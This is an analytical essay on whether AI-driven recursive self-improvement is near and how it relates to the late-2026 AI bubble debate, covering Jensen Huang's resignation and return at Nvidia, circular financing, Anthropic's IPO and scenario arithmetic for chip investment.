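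Critics also question METR's independence. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) says that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors and that Anthropic, which was about to list its shares, commissioned its report. But METR took no payment for the work. invertedpassion warns readers about the redactions and the share sale, but still concludes that a crude form of recursive self-improvement is already happening.

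Patel's argument from mathematics depends least on METR, because it would hold even if Anthropic's progress had not sped up. The sceptics also have evidence that didn't come from Anthropic, namely the figures from OpenAI and Google. But Tadepalli and Naam both use OpenAI's November post and Google's reports on its Gemini 4 models, so they too share much of their evidence.

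## Jensen Huang's resignation and the talk of an AI bubble

Patel published his essay the day after Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned. Investors and journalists were already arguing about whether AI was a bubble, and Huang's departure gave them a new reason to. Their argument was about money, and they were not replying to Patel.

### What a bubble is

AI is in a bubble if people are investing more in it than its later earnings will justify. That investment includes companies' spending on chips and data centres, and what shareholders pay for shares in AI companies.

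Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a data centre costs $10 billion and lasts five years, and its investors want a return of 10% a year. It has to earn about $2.6 billion a year after running costs. If it earns only $2 billion a year, the investors get their $10 billion back but make no return. Given the 10% they wanted, the data centre was worth only about $7.6 billion when they paid for it. In a bubble, investors overpay like this across much of an industry.

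Nobody can measure the gap while the spending is going on, because it depends on earnings that are still years away. People have to argue from signs such as share prices, rents and debts, which are easy to misread. A high share price is no sign of a bubble if earnings rise to match it, and a fall in one company's shares may mean only that the company is in trouble.

A bubble can also form around technology that works. Thompson (2026) recalls in *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* that in the early 2000s more than 95% of the fibre-optic cable in the ground was unused, because telecommunications companies had built far ahead of demand. The cable worked, and people eventually wanted it, but too late for many of the investors.

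### Huang's departure and return

*Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns* (Franzen, 2026) cites New York Times reports that Huang had extramarital affairs with a subordinate and with a businesswoman at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, and that US intelligence believes the businesswoman is a Chinese spy. The Justice Department is criminally investigating whether Megaspeed broke export controls, which restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. According to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026), the attorney general said the department had reached no conclusion about the spying allegation.

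The Times also reported on an earlier Commerce Department investigation of Megaspeed. Torres (2026), in *The Jensen Huang Debacle and the AI Bubble*, quotes the newspaper's account of how the investigation suddenly stopped in late 2025. The case moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia's top lawyer emailed the investigators to ask about it.

When Huang resigned on 12 November, Colette Kress became interim chief executive while remaining head of finance, a job she had held since 2013. Nvidia appointed its first board chair, Harvey Jones, began looking for a permanent successor and said it expected no interruption to products or deliveries. Its shares opened down 14% (Associated Press) or 12% (NBC), but were down only about 4% by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026).

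Investors treated the news that morning as bad for Nvidia and some companies that depend on it, not for all of AI. Franzen cites a Reuters report that these companies came under pressure while Nvidia's rivals AMD and Broadcom rose. If investors had expected demand for AI chips to collapse, the rivals should have fallen too. Part of the worry was whether Huang's successor would be as willing to finance other companies' expansion.

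The sell-off spread over the next few days. By 17 November Nvidia's value had fallen nearly 40% since October, and Thompson noted that an index of the whole chip industry had fallen just as far. Later that day Nvidia announced that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year, but the slide continued. Huang said he would be honoured to come back, but the board replied that it did not intend to reinstate him.

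The board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November. Three days later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #196* that the market had dropped so much that President Trump intervened to have Huang reinstated. The Associated Press story by Huamani and Madhani confirms the intervention. Trump called for Huang's return as late as Sunday night, then took credit for it on television on Monday, saying the board had done what his administration wanted.

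Nvidia described the decision more cautiously, saying that its board had voted unanimously after a series of meetings with Huang and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had satisfied the board that his return posed no national security risk. In CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, officials said Trump had pushed for the return because of concerns about the economy, which supports Mowshowitz's explanation of the motive.

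Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher that morning, at $165.57. The previous close must have been about $124, which was 48% below October's record of $239.24. After the jump, the price was still 31% below the record. Nvidia's latest profit and earnings per share imply that it has about 24 billion shares, so the jump added roughly $1 trillion to its value.

The outlook for chip sales is unlikely to have improved by a third since Friday. Investors may have been paying for Huang's ability to make deals, or for the government's support, since Trump also said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. In either case, the swing shows that Nvidia's share price that month was a poor measure of demand for AI.

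Huang is again president and chief executive. Kress has gone back to running finance, and Jones is still chair. ABC News' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026), published on the evening of 4 December, still lists Huang as chief executive. The board is continuing its own investigation, and the company is looking for its first chief compliance officer.

Nvidia's shares have remained volatile since his return. They rose 2.7% on 1 December, as AI companies continued to recover from November's sell-off, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The next day they fell more than 3%. A portfolio manager quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) thought investors had forgiven Huang but could not tell how much Congress's anger would matter.

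On 4 December, the day after Huang testified to a Senate committee, Nvidia was down 8.1% with an hour of trading left. This time its rivals fell too. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports falls of 8.1% for Broadcom, 7.8% for AMD and 12% for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

Two reports that day could explain the fall. According to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably delay its full quarterly filing. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the fourth quarter. Weak revenue at OpenAI, one of the industry's biggest customers, is an obvious reason to sell AMD shares, whereas a late filing at Nvidia is not.

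### The case for a bubble

Nvidia's sales give some idea of how much AI has to earn. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion, or about $430 billion a year at that rate. If its customers keep buying at that pace, they will lose money unless they eventually earn more than $430 billion a year from the chips, after paying for electricity, buildings and staff. Some of that may come from products that people don't think of as AI, such as better-targeted advertising. But most has to come from people and businesses paying for AI, and OpenAI is one of the main companies selling it.

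Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in one day's trading in Tokyo, partly because of the report about OpenAI. OpenAI could miss an ambitious target and still be growing fast, so the report doesn't show that AI can't pay for itself. But if companies ordered chips and data centres on the assumption that OpenAI would meet its targets, a shortfall would leave less money to pay for them.

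Critics also worry about where the customers get their money. They call it circular financing when a chipmaker invests in an AI company, the AI company pays for computing capacity in a data centre, and the data centre's owner buys the chipmaker's chips. Suppose Nvidia put $10 billion into a start-up and all of it came back as chip sales. At its gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia would report $7.5 billion of gross profit, though nobody outside these companies had paid for any AI. The arrangement would have helped the start-up grow sooner if it later found paying customers, but if it failed, Nvidia would lose both its investment and a customer.

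The International Monetary Fund examined 14 such transactions since 2023, according to Franzen. It found about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, connected with $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. These sums overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. The proportion of debt is still worrying because debt, unlike equity, must be repaid on schedule even if AI takes longer than expected to make money.

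Some lenders wanted stronger guarantees for deals backed by Nvidia even before the scandal, Reuters reported on 1 October, because they were unsure how long its chips would earn enough to cover the loans. Older chips are often the lender's security, and each new generation makes them less attractive. Nvidia replied that its outside financing partners make their own checks of customers' commitments, expected cash flows and the equipment's resale value.

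Franzen wonders how far the American AI boom rests on investors' faith in Huang, whom he calls its most influential dealmaker. In *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO*, Mills (2026) thought it impossible to exaggerate his importance to the company, the stock market and the economy. Nvidia's shares jumped 33% on his return, which suggests that many shareholders agreed.

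Émile Torres, a critic of the AI industry, made a similar argument on 10 November, two days before the resignation. Torres placed Nvidia at the centre of a "spaghetti tangle" of circular financing and quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long doubted that language models can become generally intelligent. Marcus wrote that Nvidia's fall "could tank the whole AI investment market". Torres added that the end of the bubble would probably cause a significant recession, because the American economy now depends so heavily on AI. On the day Patel's essay came out, Marcus discussed on NPR what Huang's exit meant for the AI boom, in *Jensen Huang is out* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026).

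Both of them describe how trouble would spread, but they don't show that AI's earnings will be too low. A company this important could set off a crash even in an industry whose investments were sound, if frightened lenders stopped lending to everyone at once. For the same reason, circular financing makes a bubble more dangerous but doesn't prove there is one.

Torres also quotes an estimate, from the technology critic Ed Zitron's summary of another report, that illegal diversion of chips and sales through South-East Asian intermediaries brought in over 20% of Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027, or about $43.2 billion. If a fifth of its sales depended on smuggling, better enforcement could cause a slump even if American demand held up. But the 20% and $43.2 billion figures are inconsistent. Nvidia's revenue for the second and third quarters plus its forecast for the fourth is $342 billion. $43.2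 billion is less than 13% of that, and including the first quarter would lower the share further. Megaspeed bought about $4.8 billion of chips over two years, around 4% of what Nvidia now sells in a single quarter. Nvidia had earlier investigated the smuggling allegations and found no evidence of wrongdoing.

### The case against

Thompson answers the question in his title with "No!", at least for now. His first piece of evidence comes from the economist Jason Furman. Since the end of 2019, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has risen about 135%, while those companies' earnings have risen about 125%. The price of a dollar of earnings has therefore risen only about 4%.

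Nvidia itself looked cheap. Thompson put its shares at less than 13 times earnings, about the same as the pharmacy chain CVS, whereas some favourites of the dot-com boom had traded at several hundred times earnings. Nvidia earned $2.70 a share in its latest quarter, or $10.80 a year at that rate. On that basis, the shares later cost about 15 times earnings when Huang returned and about 22 times at October's record, still far below the dot-com prices.

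This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Nvidia's earnings come from other companies' investment in AI. If those companies are buying too many chips, Nvidia's profits are inflated, and its shares will look cheap until the orders stop. A low price relative to earnings can also mean investors don't expect the earnings to last. The ratio is good evidence that shareholders aren't paying absurd prices for Nvidia's current profits, but it doesn't show whether Nvidia's customers will get their money back.

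Chip rental prices are better evidence. Furman found that the rent on an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, had risen by more than 50% since December 2025. Owners of unused fibre in 2001 could not have raised their prices. The increase also counts against lenders' fear that old chips would soon stop earning money, since customers are paying more for a four-year-old design than they did last year.

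Rents can still mislead. They show that somebody is using the chips, but a start-up may be paying them with its investors' money and losing money on every customer. AI companies pay these rents to the chips' owners, so a shortage that makes data centres profitable also makes it harder for companies like OpenAI to earn a profit.

Nvidia reported stronger results after the first articles about the resignation appeared. Franzen gives quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, the latest figure when he wrote. Five days later Nvidia reported $115.8 billion, up 20% from the previous quarter and 103% from a year earlier, with net income of $65.3 billion. It expects about $130 billion in the current quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That would be quarterly growth of 12%, down from 20% but still very fast.

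These figures make it unlikely that demand for chips had collapsed by mid-November. They come from Nvidia's earnings announcement, and the filing that the company may delay would contain the fuller accounts. A delay would not mean the figures were wrong, but anyone relying on them should want to know why it happened.

The investor Paul Kedrosky, whom Thompson calls his main source for predictions of an AI bubble, thought the resignation would change little. Chips take years to design, test and build, so Nvidia's next several products were already on the way. Franzen agrees that the resignation could not burst a bubble by itself. Installed chips keep running, and a business that finds AI useful has no reason to give it up just because Nvidia changes its chief executive. He thinks the resignation would do serious damage only if it led to lasting cuts in investment, trouble with financing or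 problems in Nvidia's operations.

Kedrosky's argument works well for engineering but less well for finance. Nvidia will keep its chip designs when its chief executive leaves, but its promise to support a customer's next data centre may depend on who runs the company. Reuters found investors worrying about this on the morning Huang resigned.

Thompson didn't think the bubble case was hard to make either. He named four dangers that could make each other worse: Huang's resignation, higher borrowing costs, signs of slower revenue growth at the leading AI companies, and an election that might have strengthened politicians opposed to AI. The board reversed the resignation six days after he wrote. Borrowing is still expensive. On 4 December the US government was paying about 5% on ten-year debt, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week. If the investors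 in the made-up data centre wanted 12% a year instead of 10%, it would have to earn about $2.8 billion a year instead of $2.6 billion. The report about OpenAI's revenue has made the danger of slower revenue growth look more serious.

### Anthropic's flotation

A week after Huang resigned, with chip shares still falling, Anthropic went public. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest IPO on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

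This suggests otherwise, since investors who had given up on AI would not have supplied $81 billion. But their enthusiasm did not extend to the rest of the industry. On the same day, the S&P 500 fell for the fifth session in a row, with Nvidia and AMD leading chipmakers down, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026). Anthropic's investors may have expected it to do well while doubting other AI companies.

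The enthusiasm for Anthropic was unsteady too. Thomas Terrats notes in Fortune that the shares fell below the offer price within a week. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that they then gained almost 11% on Friday 27 November and another 15.86% the following Monday. According to Fortune, they were about 45% above the offer price by 4 December, even as Nvidia and other AI companies dropped.

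Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and about $2.2 trillion at 45% above it. Estimates of its earnings over the coming decades can hardly have changed that much in two weeks. The price may have moved so far partly because Anthropic sold only about 5% of its shares, so a fairly small number of buyers and sellers set the price for the whole company. The fall below $83 and the recovery are both weak evidence about whether AI will earn enough.

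The flotation weakens one part of the case for a bubble. Anthropic raised the $81 billion by selling shares, so it doesn't have to repay the money as it would a loan, and it can buy computing capacity without asking a chipmaker to finance it. That makes Anthropic less likely to run out of cash if lenders become wary. But ordinary shareholders will bear more of the loss if AI's earnings fall short.

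## Press coverage, and whether a bubble would count against the prediction

Few news outlets covered Patel's essay, and most of the written responses came from newsletters and forums. One journalist who covered it, Brian Buntz of the research and development trade publication R&D World, discussed Patel's claim alongside the growing talk of a bubble and Huang's decision to step down. The aggregator NewsBreak carried his article. Buntz has also written about companies that earn money from AI without building it. For example, he reports in *Twist CEO sees potential for triple-digit AI order growth* (2026) that Twist Bioscience's revenue from AI drug discovery rose 175% in its 2026 financial year.

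The essay and the resignation came a day apart, so it is easy to see why someone would put them together. But people were arguing about an AI bubble long before either. Timothy Lee and Derek Thompson had published a guide to the argument a year earlier. When Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, updated it on 23 November, they treated the bubble and recursive self-improvement as separate debates. They list four things that would have to be true for self-improvement to be near:

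1. AI writes good code faster and better every few months.
2. It moves from narrow tasks to open-ended ones.
3. Engineers hand it more of their work with no loss of quality.
4. Researchers at the leading companies judge its work better than that of the best human programmers, and outside evaluators agree.

All four conditions could hold while AI companies lost money, and all four could fail while they made a lot of it.

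### Salvaggio's question about the "self"

In his Tech Policy Press article of 17 November, Eryk Salvaggio misquotes Patel as predicting that the world is "a couple of months away" from AI as good as the best human researchers. Patel wrote "a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away". By leaving out the first half, Salvaggio presents Patel's early case as his whole forecast and makes the central date almost two years earlier. He also cites Patel as someone whose timeline METR's report helped to shorten, although Patel says he changed his mind over the previous three months and the report was eight days old.

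These mistakes don't affect Salvaggio's main argument, which is about what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He quotes a technical paper that describes every improvement loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". Suppose an AI adjusts a training recipe to lower the pretraining loss. The loss is the signal, and it replaces a person's judgment of whether each change was worth making. If the loss keeps falling but the finished model gets no better at programming, someone has to notice and choose another signal. Salvaggio thinks today's models can't produce equally good signals for every layer of their own design, so on that view the "self" that improves is a company with people in it.

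Patel's prediction would come true at a company where some AI systems wrote the code, others chose the signals, and people decided little more than the budget, even if no single machine rewrote itself. But AI would have to take over the choice of signals, and Cindy Wu thought Patel had skipped that step.

Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer that tested AI on this kind of work. Researchers collected questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. They gave AI agents the questions but not the papers. The agents had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the human researchers graded the agents' work. By Salvaggio's account, the agents could do the engineering but "failed spectacularly" at the rest. They didn't respond to feedback, and they continued with approaches that had obviously failed.

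This experiment is some of the best evidence against Patel's first claim, because it tests the judgement that a top researcher needs. The grades may be a little harsh, since the graders had already answered the same questions themselves and might have marked down a different approach. Patel could also reply that the experiment tested last summer's AI, while his central date is two years away. Salvaggio expects believers to find that reply tempting. That reply would be more convincing if newer agents did much better in the same experiment.

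He also compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which turns a small sound into a howl. He argues that agents running on the same trained model will converge on the same ideas, and that improvement needs variety. The comparison fits a model that learns only from its own writing better than it fits agents that run experiments, because experiments can produce results that none of the agents expected. OpenAI's 10,000 agents had enough variety to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, though success is much easier to recognize in a proof than in most AI research.

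### Does a motive make the figures false?

Salvaggio questions the redactions as well as METR's ties to the industry, writing that the missing evidence would "supposedly" help other companies. His next sentence gives the date of Anthropic's IPO and the $1.4 trillion valuation it hoped for. METR had published its report two weeks before the shares began trading. Salvaggio does not say anyone falsified a number, but readers will probably take the timing as a reason for suspicion.

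A report does become weaker evidence when its source stands to gain from it. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's research has doubled in speed. With made-up numbers, a source with nothing to gain might report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. After hearing such a report, the investor should be 80% confident that the speed has doubled. A source with shares to sell might report a doubling 90% of the time if it had happened and 60% of the time if it hadn't. The investor should then be only 60% confident, which is still higher than the original 50%.

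METR had no shares to sell, so doubts about a financial motive apply mainly to what Anthropic chose to show METR and what it later removed. Anthropic's safety threshold also gave it a reason to make its progress look slow.

The same discount applies to people who expect AI shares to fall. According to 龙's *“AI空头”思考*, Jim Chanos, who founded a well-known short-selling firm, appeared on a podcast with Gary Marcus before Patel's essay. Chanos said that the return big cloud companies earn on new investment peaked in 2024 and has dropped quickly since. If the trend continues, even the best-placed of them will earn less than its cost of capital by the middle of 2027. Short sellers profit when prices fall, so he may want other people to believe this, but anyone can check the companies' accounts.

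People also don't always make the predictions that would seem to suit their finances. Few people had more to gain than Huang from the idea that AI will soon need unlimited chips. Yet at the All-In Summit, also before the essay, he described recursive self-improvement as a set of reasonable engineering ideas, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data. 龙 reports in *黄仁勋发声* that he accused some people of "weaponising" the term to suggest that AI will spiral out of control. He argued that a company can let AI improve itself internally but still has to test the product before releasing it. Huang had a financial reason to say this too, since frightened politicians might restrict chip sales. When a seller can gain from either answer, the motive doesn't help much in deciding which is right.

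### Four ways it could turn out

A research explosion could come with or without a bubble, and so could a decade of slower progress. Each of these four outcomes resembles one that someone in the debate expects or has described.

Chanos and Marcus come closest to expecting a bubble and no research explosion. Marcus thinks that simply making models bigger had stopped bringing much improvement by about 2024, and that recent gains come from the software around them. He expects OpenAI to spend about $300 billion over three or four years on the promise of a general intelligence that it doesn't know how to build. If he and Chanos are right, investors will lose a great deal of money and Patel's prediction will be wrong.

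An AI research explosion could happen without a bubble. In an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel talked to Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel said a megawatt of computing capacity costs about $10–15 million, while Anthropic's revenue per megawatt had reached as much as $50 million. If automated researchers then made the models much better and customers paid for the improvement, today's spending would look cheap.

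An AI research explosion and a bubble could happen together. If five companies automated AI research in 2028 and all soon had superb models, they could compete until prices barely covered the cost of electricity. People would get superhuman help for almost nothing, and whoever paid for the data centres would never get the money back. Marcus doubts the explosion, but his argument about prices supports this case. He says the price of a token has fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in two or three years because no company stays ahead for more than two weeks. *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026) reports Microsoft's claim that one of its new models is 98% as good as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price.

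There could be neither a bubble nor a research explosion. If AI improves steadily and businesses keep finding uses for it, investors could do well for years while people go on doing much of the research. Ege Erdil's doubts about an explosion are consistent with this outcome. Yet he and Daniel Kokotajlo both think that markets and the public still don't believe AI will transform civilisation, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s summary of their conversation with Patel, *Two AI researchers set a 2029 deadline that markets aren't pricing in* (2026).

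A crash or a rise in share prices would therefore neither refute nor confirm Patel's prediction, but a crash could still be evidence about it, depending on the cause. If thousands of businesses cancelled their AI subscriptions because the agents kept making expensive mistakes, that would suggest AI is weaker than its test scores imply, which would make both a bubble and a slow decade of research more likely. If lenders panicked because of a scandal at Nvidia, the crash would provide almost no evidence about what AI can do.

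Even the cancelled subscriptions would count less against Patel than against someone who thought AI could already do most office work, because Patel already thinks today's AI is weak at most jobs.

### What a crash would do to research

A crash could also make Patel's prediction fail by cutting the supply of chips. This is an inference, since his critics mostly argue about research and the people writing about Nvidia about money, but several of them describe parts of how a crash could have this effect.

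Azhar (2026) explains in *Jensen Huang and the future of the AI boom* that Nvidia's financial guarantees helped start "neoclouds", young companies that build data centres and rent out the chips. Patience reported six days after the resignation that the neoclouds Nvidia had backed were finding it harder to raise money. If that continues, some of them will cancel data centres they had planned to open in 2028, and the AI companies that expected to rent those chips will run fewer experiments and fewer automated researchers.

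Because chips arrive some time after they are funded, a crash threatens a forecast that spans years much more than one that spans months. Dylan Patel puts AI investment at a little over $1 trillion this year and more than $2 trillion in 2028. Suppose companies plan to spend $1 trillion in 2026, $1.5 trillion in 2027 and $2 trillion in 2028, for a total of $4.5 trillion. If a crash at the end of 2026 halved spending in the next two years, the total would fall to $2.75 trillion, about 61% of the plan.

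In January 2027, the early end of Patel's range, almost nothing would have changed, because companies would already have bought and installed the chips in use that month. By the end of 2028, his central date, 39% of the planned new compute would be missing. If automated research then went at 61% of the speed he expected, the progress he expected it to compress into one year would take nearly 20 months. It would finish in August 2030, after his deadline, even if AI had matched the best researchers on time.

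This calculation probably exaggerates the damage. It leaves out chips from before 2026 and assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic would lose as much as everyone else. Dylan Patel says about a third of the compute coming online this year is for those two companies. If the total halved, they could keep the same amount by taking two thirds of what was left. He expects them to outbid other buyers anyway, because they earn more from each chip.

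Anthropic and OpenAI would also need less help from investors than they did a year ago. Until the beginning of this year, they paid for their growth with investors' money. Anthropic began making a profit in the second quarter, and Dylan Patel thought OpenAI might follow in the third. He says both still raise money to grow faster, but they fund more and more of the business from revenue.

Anthropic's contracts make the effect of a crash harder to predict. In *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, Lorica (2026) discusses the company's listing papers with the investor Evangelos Simoudis, and they list "mounting compute commitments" among the risks. A contract for chips protects the next few months of research from a fall in the stock market, as long as the supplier stays in business. But Anthropic has to pay for the chips even if its revenue disappoints.

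In that case it might rent less computing power for research and use more of its chips to serve paying customers. The August interview describes the leading companies doing the opposite, shifting from serving customers to research as recursive self-improvement gets closer. A company can afford to do that when investors are patient. If it had to cover its costs every quarter, its research could slow down even if it kept all its chips.

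A crash could help some researchers, too. When a neocloud goes bankrupt, its chips still work, and whoever buys them cheaply can rent them out for less. A company with plenty of cash might get more compute in 2027 than it could have afforded in a boom. The benefit would be temporary, because nobody would be building the next generation of data centres.

The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, which came out four days after Huang resigned, may have a similarly mixed effect. It takes customers away from data-centre owners, which is bad for their lenders, but it leaves more chips for American researchers if those chips stay in use.

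### How belief in an explosion affects investment

The forecasts also influence investment. On 27 November, 24/7 Wall St. used the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo to advise Nvidia's shareholders. It described the gap between a 20% and a 50% chance of an explosion as "the entire bull case for compute demand".

That is an overstatement, because Nvidia's customers were already buying over $100 billion of data-centre equipment a quarter with no sign of an explosion. But the size of the gap can matter a lot to a share price. If an Nvidia share would be worth $100 without an explosion and $400 with one, an investor who agrees with Erdil should pay up to $160, and one who agrees with Kokotajlo up to $250, which is 56% more. Essays like Patel's could therefore raise share prices before AI has done anything new, if enough investors believe them.

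The higher prices make it easier for companies to raise money for chips, and more chips speed up research. To that extent, belief in an explosion makes one more likely. That belief can also produce a bubble if investors pay for an explosion that comes too late to benefit them. 24/7 Wall St. suggests that Erdil's median forecast of 2040 for full automation gives the case for building data centres "a long tail". That may be right for the industry as a whole, but chips bought in 2026 will have to earn back their cost long before 2040.

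In August the two Patels discussed a more alarming possibility, that AI investment could cause a debt crisis. They expect total investment to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade. In this scenario, the big technology companies would borrow so much that interest rates rose for everybody. Countries with little stake in AI might then go bankrupt, and shares in other industries might crash. Goldman Sachs has forecast a similar total of $10–12 trillion for data centres, and Chanos called such numbers absurd.

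So the bubble could do its worst damage outside AI. But higher interest rates would also make data centres more expensive, so new ones would need higher revenues to be worth building. If the research explosion Patel predicts takes until 2030, the investment that makes it possible will have to continue through several years of these conditions.

### Could advanced AI hurt Nvidia?

The calculation about Nvidia's shares assumed that the company would gain from an explosion. Thompson raises the possibility that artificial general intelligence could hurt Nvidia, even though its chips made such AI possible. Judging from how Nvidia makes its money, this could happen in at least two ways.

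AI could help other companies design chips. Nvidia has 85% of the market, according to a figure Azhar cites, and keeps about 75% of its revenue as gross profit. Margins that high attract competitors, but designing a leading chip takes years and many specialists. If AI did most of the specialists' work, Nvidia's largest customers could more easily make their own chips.

The other concerns software. Huang has said that none of the popular tools for building AI models would exist without cuDNN, a library of code that Nvidia wrote for its own chips. Programs that depend on such libraries are hard to move to another company's hardware. But moving them is a well-defined engineering task, and anyone can check whether a program still works after the move and how fast it runs. Even Nathan Lambert, who doubts that superintelligence is coming, expects AI to be superhuman at similar work within a few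 years.

Suppose Nvidia makes a chip for $25,000 and sells it for $100,000, a gross margin of 75%. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the price would fall to $50,000 and Nvidia's gross profit per chip would fall from $75,000 to $25,000. Even if customers then bought twice as many chips, Nvidia's total gross profit would fall by a third.

If the price of computing halved, Nvidia's shareholders would do badly, but an AI company with the same budget could run twice as many experiments. In the earlier example, an explosion might then make an Nvidia share worth $50 instead of $400. An investor who thought the chance of an explosion was 20% should pay up to $90 for a share, and one who thought it was 50% should pay only up to $75. If Nvidia's shares collapsed because investors had come to think an explosion was more likely, the collapse would be evidence for Patel's prediction.
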